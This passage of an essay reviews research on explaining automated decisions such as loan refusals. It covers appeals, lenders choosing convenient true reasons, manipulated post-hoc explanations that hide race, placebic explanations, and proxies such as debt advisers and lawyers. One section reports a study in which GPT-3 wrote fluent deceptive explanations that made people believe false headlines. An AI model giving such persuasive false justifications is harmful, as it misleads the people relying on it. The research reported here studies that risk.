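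They also suggest that a justification can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept for someone who shares the institution's aims. This is good for the applicant if the lender was right to refuse him, but if the lender was wrong, he may not make a complaint he would have won.

### Four purposes of giving reasons

This worry is central to *The Case Against Explainability* by Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023). They identify four purposes for which the law often requires people to give reasons, and argue that explanations of AI outputs serve only one of them.

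| Purpose | How reasons serve it when a person decides | The objection when a machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | Someone who expects to give reasons takes more care | The model makes the same prediction whether or not anyone explains it |
| Due process | Reasons help people rebut a decision and judge their chances on appeal | Methods such as SHAP give experts a clue to the cause, and most people cannot interpret it |
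| Respect for human agency | Reasons treat both sides as people who can act on reasons | No human decision-maker remains, and a machine may be unable to respect anyone |
| The decision-maker's authority | Reasons make people readier to accept a decision and the body behind it | None: explanations do this well, even when the output is wrong |

An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A supreme court gives reasons even though nobody can appeal its judgment, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that the losing side can still criticise those reasons in public. They fear that explanations of AI decisions will persuade people to accept those decisions without having made anyone decide more carefully. They cite GPT-4, then a new model, which could give a coherent explanation for a nonsensical answer. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes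 harm the people subject to decisions more than it helps them, though they admit they have no alternative to offer.

Their argument assumes that a machine has replaced the person who used to decide, but often it hasn't. If the loan officer makes the final decision, or a colleague reviews complaints, the lender can require that person to give reasons, and writing them may make that person more careful. This reply works only if the reasons are the reviewer's own. An officer who copies the attribution into a letter has exercised no judgement, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that many people would accept a wrong score even when shown an explanation.

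People also make decisions before the system runs. An analyst at the invented lender chose to deduct 8 points for a rural address. He might not have done so if he had known that every rural applicant would read about the deduction in a refusal letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations could influence the people who design and deploy a system, but they expect the effect to be weak. They offer no evidence for this, and the effect could plausibly be stronger, because a company's lawyers would read the letter too.

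Their objection about due process applies more to charts and heat maps than to plain sentences. Nobody needs training to understand "an income of 42 would have been enough". Their point about incentives is stronger. The applicant wants the explanation in order to overturn the decision, but the lender wants the decision to stand and so has a motive to choose the reason that is hardest to dispute. On respect, a defender can reply that the lender owes the applicant reasons, and that people run the lender whatever software it uses.

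Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations lead people to challenge decisions. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies. In one, explanations made people feel better informed but did not by themselves lead them to question the decision process. In the other, counterfactual explanations led people to challenge the system by revealing inconsistencies in it. A counterfactual like "with an urban address you would have got the loan" shows the questionable rule directly, so it seems more likely to provoke a challenge than a general account of the scoring.

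### What developers write for patients

All of this assumes that someone can write an explanation the decision subject understands. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this with 194 graduate students taking a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had internship, research or work experience in data science. They had about eight hours to explain a model that grades photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They wrote a general explanation of the system, such as a handbook for the nurses or volunteers using it, and an explanation of a single result, such as a handout for a patient.

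In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy to follow but lost no marks for ignoring it. Some got a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation, and others got that sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. The policy gave one of two purposes, effective collaboration between people and AI or the dignity of individuals, or no purpose. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference. In the second experiment, all 70 students got the detailed policy and the course graded them on compliance. They met more of the requirements, but only 20% said what personal data the system used and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

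The researchers then judged whether the intended readers could have used the explanations, and found four common failures.

| Failure | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of accounts of a single result, 12% of general accounts | A printed list of SHAP values for the top row of pixels in a photograph |
| The reader needed to know machine learning | 88% of all solutions | Terms such as "confusion matrix", or highlighted patches with no word on what they meant |
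| The patient needed medical knowledge | 22% of accounts of a single result | "Neovascularization", with no definition |
| It ignored how people would use the system | 66% of solutions | Accuracy figures for different groups, with no advice on which patients needed extra care |

Grading led to a statistically significant reduction in only the last of these failures, mostly in the handbooks. Some students resented the task, and one wrote that engineers should work on actual systems instead of documentation.

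The 88% is the researchers' own judgement, since no nurse or patient read the explanations. They had interviewed clinicians and patients beforehand, and two raters who checked a sample agreed closely, but they acknowledge that they may be harsher than ordinary users. The students also had no patients or clinicians to consult, whereas a company making a medical device would. But they had just had lectures and a lab session on explanation, which many working developers never get. The experiment is good evidence that a company shouldn't leave this job to its engineers and a policy document, but much weaker evidence that nobody can do it, since a few students did.

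One of the better handouts told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described how it could affect their sight, and urged them to see a specialist quickly. Nahar and colleagues consulted clinicians who would have included less than even the handouts that avoided all four failures. Their ideal handout was closer to just the result, the personal data used, the next step, and someone to contact with questions or doubts. It would include almost nothing about why the model graded the eye as it did. This is probably fine for a patient who needs treatment, because a specialist will examine the eye again. A refused borrower usually gets no second assessment, so the reasons are more useful to him.

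### Having the time to use an explanation

An applicant who understands an explanation still has to act on it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) call it a "transparency fallacy" to treat a right to an explanation as a remedy, since most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They compare it to online consent, where people formally control their data but in practice click through whatever appears. They put more hope in duties on the organisations that build and run systems, such as assessing risks in advance. Kolářová and Schmude, who want more information for decision subjects, concede much of this. They say that institutions should be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate, and that burdening individuals leads them to disengage and waive their rights.

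US health insurance figures suggest that the problem is large. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments and must give a reason when they refuse. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, by the health policy organisation KFF (2025), insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

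The figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so most of the refusals that weren't appealed may have been sound. But if one in five of those would have been overturned on appeal, more than half a million people went without an approval they could have won. Appeals are clearly worthwhile for those who make them, which is the best answer to Edwards and Veale. Their point about everyone else still holds, because most people didn't appeal even when they were given a reason.

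An explanation can help the invented lender's applicant decide whether to appeal, but he needs it less if appealing is easy. Suppose a wrong refusal sets him back the equivalent of five hours, an appeal takes two hours, and appeals succeed whenever the refusal was wrong. If one refusal in ten is wrong and he has no explanation, appealing gains him an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours for two hours' work, so he shouldn't appeal. If the explanation shows him the outdated address and raises his chance of success to 90%, he gains an average of 4.5 hours for the same work. An applicant whose details are all correct learns that an appeal would probably waste his time. If the lender cut the appeal to ten minutes, every refused applicant would have reason to appeal, with or without an explanation. The American who preferred an appeal to an explanation was therefore making a sensible choice if the appeal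 was easy.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly that requiring businesses and professionals to give people information before they choose regularly fails. Lawmakers constantly impose such requirements, as with loan terms, privacy policies and medical consent forms, but people don't read the disclosures, don't understand them or don't use them. Simplifying each form helps little because people have so many others to read. Disclosure stays popular, in their view, because it costs governments almost nothing and makes them appear to have acted.

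People should be more likely to read an explanation of a refusal than these forms, because it arrives after something has gone wrong, concerns their own case, and may be something they asked for. Somebody who ignored 40 pages of loan terms may well read three sentences on why he can't have the loan. People would be less likely to read explanations if organisations sent them for every automated decision, including approvals and trivial ones, because there would be too many, as there are with privacy notices. This is a reason to send explanations with refusals and other serious decisions, and to offer the rest on request.

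Low take-up also matters less when one complaint can change a practice. One man's complaint led to a ban on Svea's scoring method for every applicant. But too few people are likely to complain, because each makes all the effort and gets only a small part of the benefit.

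## How can explanations mislead the people who receive them?

An applicant who acts on a lender's explanation can end up worse off than if he had ignored it. The lender, which would usually prefer its refusals to stand, may give him a false reason, or a true one chosen because it is unlikely to cause trouble. Even a lender that does not want to mislead him may make the score look more reliable than it is.

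### Choosing among true reasons

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a rural address. He would have got the loan with an income of 42 or an urban address, but the lender's letter mentions only the income. That reason is true, but he starts looking for better-paid work and never learns that his address counted against him.

A feature attribution gives the lender just as much choice. Instead of comparing the applicant with an urban one, the lender could compare him with a successful applicant from his own area, who has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a score of 25 − 3 − 8 = 14.

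| Baseline applicant | Income | Debt | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, income 40, debt 10 | −5 | 0 | −8 | −13 |
| Rural, income 50, debt 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Comparing applicants with their neighbours sounds fair, but the address drops out of the account because both people have a rural one.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that every post-hoc method gives the person using it some freedom over what the explanation shows, and that whether this matters depends on the interests of those involved. In a cooperative context, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing. The clearest case is developers debugging their own model. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use the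 explanation to allege discrimination, so it has no incentive to show how its model works.

Only a true explanation helps people decide whether to trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Bordt and colleagues point out that repeated dealings help keep people honest, because someone whose explanations keep turning out wrong loses other people's trust. A rejected loan applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the lender again, so the lender risks little by misleading him.

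According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no true reason for its decision that a court could order the lender to give. A model can use only the information in its data, so if smoking causes a disease but the data include only age and blood pressure, the explanation may name age. There is also no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility among the inputs. Every method relies on assumptions, and the provider makes four choices that affect the result.

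| The provider's choice | Its effect on the explanation |
|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and the same model |
| The method's settings | LIME's result depends on how many altered copies it makes and how heavily it weights the closest ones |
| The model itself | Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions in a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP attributions could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed |
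| The reference data | In a made-up dataset with two groups, comparing a person with one group instead of everybody moved almost all the responsibility from one input to another |

Counterfactuals give a lender even more explanations to choose from. In a standard German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual. When they compared two types of model that had reached the same decision about a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that held for one also held for the other. A lender could therefore change the available reasons just by switching models.

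The applicant cannot detect any of this, because he sees only one explanation and it is true. The explanation may not even show whether the model works. SHAP attributions from a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

A proxy such as a debt adviser might do better, because she can compare clients. Suppose the lender also refused her second client, who has an income of 20, a debt of 10 and an urban address. He scored 10 − 3 = 7, and the lender told him that an income of 26 would have been enough. Neither client's letter mentions an address. But both clients have the same debt, and the lender wanted an income of 42 from the first and 26 from the second, so the adviser can tell that something else affects the score. The lender could prevent this by writing only that income was too low. The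 adviser would then have to compare her clients with similar people who got loans, and those people rarely visit a debt adviser.

An auditor with access to the model could recompute the attribution with an urban baseline and see the address appear in the result. Bordt and colleagues think this would be a poor use of her time. She could read the code to rule out crude tampering, but she could not show that the lender's choice was wrong, because she would have no correct explanation to compare the lender's explanation with. Once she can query the model, she can test its decisions for discrimination directly.

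Their argument is persuasive about letters to refused applicants, but the line between the two contexts is less clear than they suggest. They treat the relationship as cooperative when a company builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who use it. The company wants the tool to work, but it also wants to sell it, and doctors who trust the tool are more likely to renew the contract. The officer at the invented lender may have a similar relationship with the supplier of the scoring software. Conversely, the lender loses a good customer when it refuses someone because of an outdated address, so on that point it shares the applicant's interest.

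Bordt and colleagues expect simple models that people can read directly to be harder to manipulate, but they say they know of no research that has tested this in an adversarial context. The example of the invented lender suggests that a readable model isn't enough. Anyone could understand the lender's formula, but the applicant is still misled because the lender shows him a letter instead.

Requiring the lender to give every sufficient reason would solve the problem here, since it would add only one sentence to the letter. For a model with more than 100 counterfactuals per person, the same rule would produce a document that few people would read, and somebody would still have to decide which reasons to list first.

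A true reason can also go out of date. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that unscrupulous providers can exploit people's assumption that the model will stay the same. The applicant might spend two years raising his income to 42 and find that the lender now requires 45.

### Giving false reasons

Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone who controls a system can also make post-hoc explanation methods produce innocuous reasons for its decisions. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) measured how much misleading explanations affect readers with relevant knowledge. They recruited 47 law students who said they knew at least something about bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or reoffend. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail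 and previous failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted most. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
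|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation with only the facts students wanted | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each explanation predicted the model's output correctly in more than 97% of cases. Researchers call this match *fidelity* and often use it to judge explanations. Fidelity is a weaker property than *faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to report what actually produced the output. Other facts about a defendant often correlate with race, so an explanation that never mentions race can still accurately predict the decisions of a model that relies on it.

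Only about ten students saw each version, and law students are not judges, so the exact percentages mean little. The gap is still large, and carelessness does not seem to explain it. The students looked for race and gender, as lawyers should, but the researchers had removed them from the explanations. Most students still trusted the model when warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

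Six other students used a tool that let them explore several explanations of the same model and see, for instance, how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that letting people ask their own questions protects them from misleading explanations better than expertise does.

Language models can easily produce another kind of false explanation, a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI labelled each headline true or false, and participants could then revise their ratings. About half of them saw only the label, while the rest also saw a reason, which GPT-3 had written by completing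 a sentence such as "This is FALSE because". Half of the feedback was wrong.

When an AI wrongly labelled false headlines as true, people's belief in them rose by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than a wrong label alone did. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but this doesn't prove that the deceptive ones were better arguments, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when an AI agrees but can lower it a lot when the AI disagrees.

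People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation was illogical, meaning that its reason would not have supported the label even if the reason had been true. People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no better protected than others. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were more likely to believe it if it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest that overconfidence was the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel well informed.

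These explanations gave reasons why a headline was true or false, not an account of how the AI had reached its label, so the experiment is closer to a chatbot defending a wrong answer than to a bank explaining a score. GPT-3 is also an old model, and the researchers picked its most relevant output and checked it by hand. They expect newer models to be able to deceive more persuasively, but their experiment can't show how much more.

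A person reading a single false explanation can't look up a factor that the provider has hidden, though they can reject an argument that doesn't follow and check a factual claim about the world. A public defender with many clients might notice that Black and white defendants with similar records got different scores, whatever reasons were given. An auditor who can query the model could confirm the difference.

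### Honest explanations that persuade too much

An explanation can mislead without anyone lying. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason and 94% when told the person was in a rush. When the only reason was that the person had to make copies, which is true of everyone using a copying machine, 93% agreed.

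Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations on a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

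| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt that they understood the algorithm better after reading text with no information about it. The choice of lunch is harder to interpret, because the text also stated that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That claim may have persuaded people to choose the salad, even though the reason given was empty. The groups were tiny, all the participants had a background in IT, and a bad lunch does little harm. Eiband and colleagues present the results as a reason for larger studies, including some of high-risk decisions.

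In a later experiment, people who were given explanations for an AI's predictions reported trusting the AI more, but were less likely to follow it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. After answering alone, they saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. Half of them also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. This group was also more critical of the AI's performance.

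Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also taken longer and scored better before seeing the AI (70% against 63%), so they may have had less reason to change their minds. The experiment is still useful evidence against the idea that any plausible text persuades people. However, participants had heard part of each song and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while a refused loan applicant has nothing similar to compare with the lender's explanation.

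In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call the unintended harmful effects of explanations "pitfalls", in contrast to *dark patterns*, which are designs that trick people on purpose. In the study they use as an example, people watched videos of three robots carrying food to stranded space explorers across a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible action was.

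People trusted the numbers too much whether or not they had a background in AI. Participants with an AI background associated mathematics with logical thinking, rated the robot as more intelligent, and expected to be able to use the numbers later, even though the numbers contained no information about why one action was better than another. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected either reaction, but someone who knows about this pitfall can exploit it deliberately. For example, a lender could send rejected loan applicants a page of decimals.

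Explanations can also lower trust when they shouldn't. In an image-classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate they had seen it be. This seems to conflict with the robot study. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can see when an explanation of a picture makes no sense, but few people feel able to say so about a column of figures. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) counts such misplaced distrust as a harm in its own right, since people may reject good advice. It also warns of an illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand a model that is too complex for them.

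These results raise the question of whether an explanation steers people or teaches them something. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, addresses this with two terms from behavioural science. A *nudge* changes what people do by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. A *boost* gives people knowledge or skills that they can use again. Franklin suggests that attributions for a single decision work more like nudges, while global explanations and counterfactuals work more like boosts.

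He has no data but proposes a test in which doctors would look for pneumonia in X-rays, some alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI and one of two kinds of explanation. Two weeks later, they would all do the task again without the AI. Doctors would keep their improvement if they had learned something, and lose it if the explanation had only steered them.

The test would suit operators, who do the same task many times, but it is less useful for applicants. The example of the invented lender also casts some doubt on classing counterfactuals as boosts. The statement "An income of 42 would have been enough" gives the applicant one fact about one decision, and the lender chose that fact. It steers him towards earning more and away from complaining. He would learn how the system works only if he could try other incomes, debts and addresses himself.

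Excessive trust is the hardest of these problems for any recipient to catch. Readers can't easily notice it in themselves, because being persuaded feels much the same as understanding. A proxy who compares many letters may find nothing wrong with any of them. Even an auditor with full access to the model would miss it if she examined only the model, because the error is in how people react. She would have to study those reactions, for instance by comparing how many wrong scores loan officers accept with and without the explanation. Eiband and colleagues suggest adding a group that sees an empty explanation. If the real explanation works no better than the empty one, its content isn't helping.

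### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these findings come from experiments, so a sceptic can fairly object that they show what could happen rather than what companies do. The law students were not deploying AI systems. Bordt and colleagues used public datasets to show that a provider has room to choose, but did not document a provider abusing that freedom. Ehsan and Riedl accept that a pitfall does not always lead to harm and say that nobody yet knows enough to predict when it will.

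The Svea case is evidence from a deployed system. The company's account of its reasons kept changing, and the applicant learned only through the Ombudsman's investigation that his sex and first language had counted against him. He was misled, though nothing shows that Svea meant to deceive him, and he could not have discovered those factors by reading the company's replies more carefully.

One case doesn't show how common such explanations are. Perhaps few refused applicants have received explanations from AI systems, since the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated in 2020 served engineers and operators. A shortage of known cases would also be weak evidence that lenders behave well, because a lender can mislead applicants by selecting a convenient reason that is true, and nobody checking the explanation would find a false statement.

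Given the incentives, lenders probably mislead applicants more often by choosing which true reasons to mention than by lying. To invent reasons, a lender needs staff who will write them and keep quiet, and it risks penalties if an investigator compares the explanations with the model. A lender that always mentions income first can say it wanted to give customers something they could act on. It may even believe this, and some applicants would agree that income is the more useful reason to hear, since they can raise their income more easily than they can move house.

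## When should an explanation be written for a proxy?

A lender that mentions only income in its refusal letters can mislead every applicant who gets one, but a debt adviser who reads several of the letters may notice that they are inconsistent with each other. She could do much more if the lender also wrote an explanation for her. How much that would help refused applicants depends on whom she works for and how many of them meet an adviser.

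### Advocates and staff

Some proxies are advocates who act for the decision subject, such as lawyers, social workers, relatives, trade unions and patient groups. Others are staff of the organisation behind the decision, such as a bank employee who has to tell customers that an automated system has turned them down. Staff count as proxies only when they pass on a decision they did not make. The loan officer at the invented lender is an operator because she can overrule a score, but she would become a proxy if the lender took that power away and she could only tell applicants the result.

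An advocate reads an explanation to find grounds for disputing the decision. A bank employee may notice the same grounds but may not feel free to point them out because she works for the bank. Giving her the explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone on the applicant's side has seen it.

Researchers also use "proxy" in an unrelated sense, for a task that stands in for making a real decision. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, called it a proxy task when they asked people to predict an AI's answer about a meal. Experimenters also use stand-in participants, such as crowd workers in place of doctors. Someone who plays a patient in an experiment isn't acting on behalf of a real one, so such experiments are not evidence about advocates or staff.

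### The argument for community advocates

Asghari and colleagues argue that public and community advocates should be an audience in their own right. Their examples include a charity for cancer patients, an online community and a civil rights campaign.

Asghari and colleagues point out that a patient deciding on surgery or chemotherapy would struggle to judge a system's accuracy figures, and that even highly educated people are often bad at statistics. Advocates tend to know more about how AI systems work, especially how a system might treat their own community unfairly. They are also in constant contact with that community, so they can explain what they learn in terms its members understand, and people often learn complicated things better from their peers. A doctor could do some of this, but may not have the time or the sensitivity. According to Asghari and colleagues, this is often why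 patients form support groups.

Asghari and colleagues conclude that advocates need a different explanation than individuals do. A patient with one test result can't tell whether the tool works less well for women over 70. A group with several hundred members might suspect it, and would want to know how the system behaves overall. Ideally, advocates would get a global explanation, and at least a description of the training data and the results of any tests for bias. They should also be able to ask questions and take part in the design before the system is used. Advocates can teach developers about the community, so Asghari and colleagues don't see the relationship as purely adversarial.

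The plan looks weak in one part, because advocates would get the local explanation of a decision from the person they are helping. If the lender's letter mentions only income, the debt adviser has only the same partial account as her client. She would be better off if he could authorise the lender to send her the full record of his case.

The argument came out of a five-day research workshop, and Asghari and colleagues did not test it. They accept that advocates would need training. A patient group may know a great deal about a disease and nothing about machine learning, so its expertise needs to be checked. Studies of people who already help others challenge decisions are better evidence.

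### Challenging refusals near Chennai and Boston

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) spoke to 29 people near Chennai in India and 15 in the Boston area. The Indian applicants were Irula, members of an Indigenous community, and wanted free land deeds, which they needed before they could build houses. The American applicants wanted public housing or rent vouchers, or were trying to keep them. The researchers also interviewed officials, lawyers, case managers and the staff of a non-governmental organisation (NGO). People made the decisions in both places, but developers are building algorithms for similar decisions.

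One woman near Boston won an appeal after the housing authority refused her priority status. Her case manager understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal, but afterwards the woman said she still didn't know why the authority had refused her. She had been reluctant to appeal because, as an immigrant, she didn't want to "stir up trouble". A better letter might not have helped her, while the case manager's understanding was enough to win. But she also said she wouldn't appeal another time, so the help hadn't prepared her to challenge a later refusal.

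Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help accompaniment. The physician Paul Farmer used the word for medical care that includes solidarity with patients and help with problems such as money. The helper stays until the person being helped considers the job done.

Much of the work near Chennai was clerical. The NGO's coordinators told families to copy their applications and asked officials to sign and date the copies at follow-up meetings, so nobody could claim an application had never arrived. Near Boston, a case manager noticed that housing staff were demanding information that the state's rules did not require. Applicants there generally had ten days to answer the housing authority, and case managers made sure they were ready.

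Lawyers knew which facts would count as a defence. One said that tenants who appeal alone may just apologise and promise that it won't happen again. He would instead tell the authority that his client was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor would reassess the medication. The tenant already knows these facts but not that they matter, and a list of the factors behind the decision wouldn't tell her that. Karusala and colleagues therefore suggest adding common defences to explanations, along with the kinds of background information that could support an appeal.

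Advocates also brought cases together. An Indian official had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to a woman whose husband had disappeared, because she had no death certificate. He granted them after she and others in similar circumstances went to him as a group. To prepare a case against tenant-screening software, one of the Boston lawyers worked with housing organisations to find people it had turned down, and investigated which kinds of application it accepted. The lawyer's work is the best support in the study for Asghari and colleagues' argument, since no single applicant could have made that comparison.

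The researchers recruited many participants through an NGO, lawyers and case managers. People who never found help are probably underrepresented, so the interviews are better evidence of what proxies can do than of how often people have one.

### Explanations that lawyers can use

*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) treats legal representatives as a separate audience from decision-makers and the people subject to their decisions. It argues that companies have a commercial reason to make explanations useful to the doctors who work with their systems, but no such reason to help a patient dispute the result. If the patient sues, the patient's lawyer has to find out what happened inside the system, and the side that controls the system has the advantage.

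Getting access doesn't solve the problem. Mansi and colleagues cite a study of public defenders who examined forensic software. The defenders had evaluations of its performance but still struggled to build a case, partly because they did not understand how people develop and use such tools. In other research the paper cites, judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive, although these are probably the easiest kind for an applicant to understand. A lawyer who wants to use one in court may have to turn it into something more familiar, such as a comparison between two real applicants.

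They also distinguish two kinds of information. *Legally informative* information is about the law itself, such as a doctor's liability when she makes the final decision with a tool her hospital built. *Legally actionable* information is anything people can use in a legal dispute, even if it doesn't mention the law, as lawyers use a doctor's notes in a malpractice suit. At the invented lender, the deadline for complaints would be legally informative, and a record showing that the system used an old address would be legally actionable. The lender's lawyers have little reason to object to printing the deadline, but an obvious reason to leave out the record.

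Mansi and colleagues have not yet designed or tested such an explanation. They propose that researchers, developers and lawyers begin by studying lawsuits together to see which facts mattered. Since many harms never reach a court, they would also study databases of reported incidents.

### Health workers in rural India

Community health workers have something in common with both advocates and staff. They come from the communities they serve, and Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) describe them as a critical link to the public health service. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) puts their number in India's main programme at over a million. These workers, known as ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), get two to four weeks of training.

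Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand then it will have value*, interviewed health workers in rural India who had tried a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. Okolo and colleagues report that explanations could help workers learn new skills and increase patients' trust in both the AI tools and the workers.

More trust helps only if the worker has understood the explanation. According to Sehgal and colleagues, even simple visual explanations in the jaundice study led to widespread misinterpretation. They also write that the health workers in the 2021 study knew little about AI and often assumed its outputs were infallible. A mother who trusts her local health worker may believe the worker's misreading more readily than she would believe a screen. A developer could test for misreadings by asking a health worker to explain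 a result to a parent and then asking the parent what it meant.

### Staff who answer for a system's decision

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked with AI systems. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software assigned shifts or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, and the workers demonstrated the systems they used.

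The doctors made the final decisions themselves, whereas the finance workers told customers whether an automated system had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an *explainer-of-record*, the person who answers for an AI decision on an institution's behalf.

The finance workers often had little to pass on. One loan officer said the system might return only a "no" or "refer with caution". In another case, the system approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he was sorry. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add such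 information.

Lee and colleagues call this gap *accountability-authority asymmetry*. The workers still had to justify the outcome, although the system now decided it. To narrow the gap, the researchers propose "relay-capable" explanations, which give workers reasons and alternatives to use when talking with a customer. In a design exercise in the same sessions, finance workers came up with explanations for customers to read, including the changes that would lead to a different result. Lee and colleagues also want workers to be able to add context or override a decision.

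A banker's ability to override a refusal matters more to the customer than the ability to explain it. A banker who can explain a refusal clearly but cannot change it may only be better at getting people to accept it. Even the formal power to override may not be enough. Asghari and colleagues cite research on an employment office where staff could override a system's classification of job-seekers but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

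The study is better evidence of what staff lack than of what would help customers. It included only five finance workers, all of whom worked with the same type of system, and no customers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the system's role from that of working in finance.

### What the explanation would contain

Suppose the invented lender refuses the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, and its records still show the rural address he left last year. He goes to a debt adviser. The table shows what the lender could send the adviser, using invented repayment figures.

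| Part of the explanation | What the lender would write | How the adviser could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons she can repeat | He scored 4 and needed 10. The formula took off 8 points for a rural address and 3 for his debt. | Ask him whether the address is right |
| Comparable cases | An applicant with the same income and debt but an urban address scored 12 and got the loan. | Show a reviewer how much the address mattered |
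| Error rates by group | Among borrowers who scored 10 to 12, 96% of rural and 90% of urban borrowers repaid. | Argue that the deduction is too large |
| Evidence that would change the result | Proof of an urban address, or of an income of 42, or of an income of 36 and no debt | Tell him which documents to bring |
| Route of appeal | The deadline, and the name of a reviewer who can overrule the score | File the appeal in time |

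The adviser can settle this case with the first row and a copy of his tenancy agreement. If he still lived in the countryside, the fourth row would be more useful. With his debt paid off, he would need an income of only 36, since 18 − 0 − 8 = 10, and a debt adviser could help him plan for that.

The lender can't directly measure its error rate for refused applicants, because it never lent them the money and so doesn't know how many would have repaid. But it can compare the rural and urban borrowers it only just approved. If the rural borrowers repay more often than urban borrowers with the same scores, the formula probably underestimates how likely rural applicants are to repay. In the table, 4% of the rural borrowers failed to repay, compared with 10% of the urban ones. That wouldn't prove that this applicant would have repaid, but it would give the adviser an argument that applies to all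 her rural clients.

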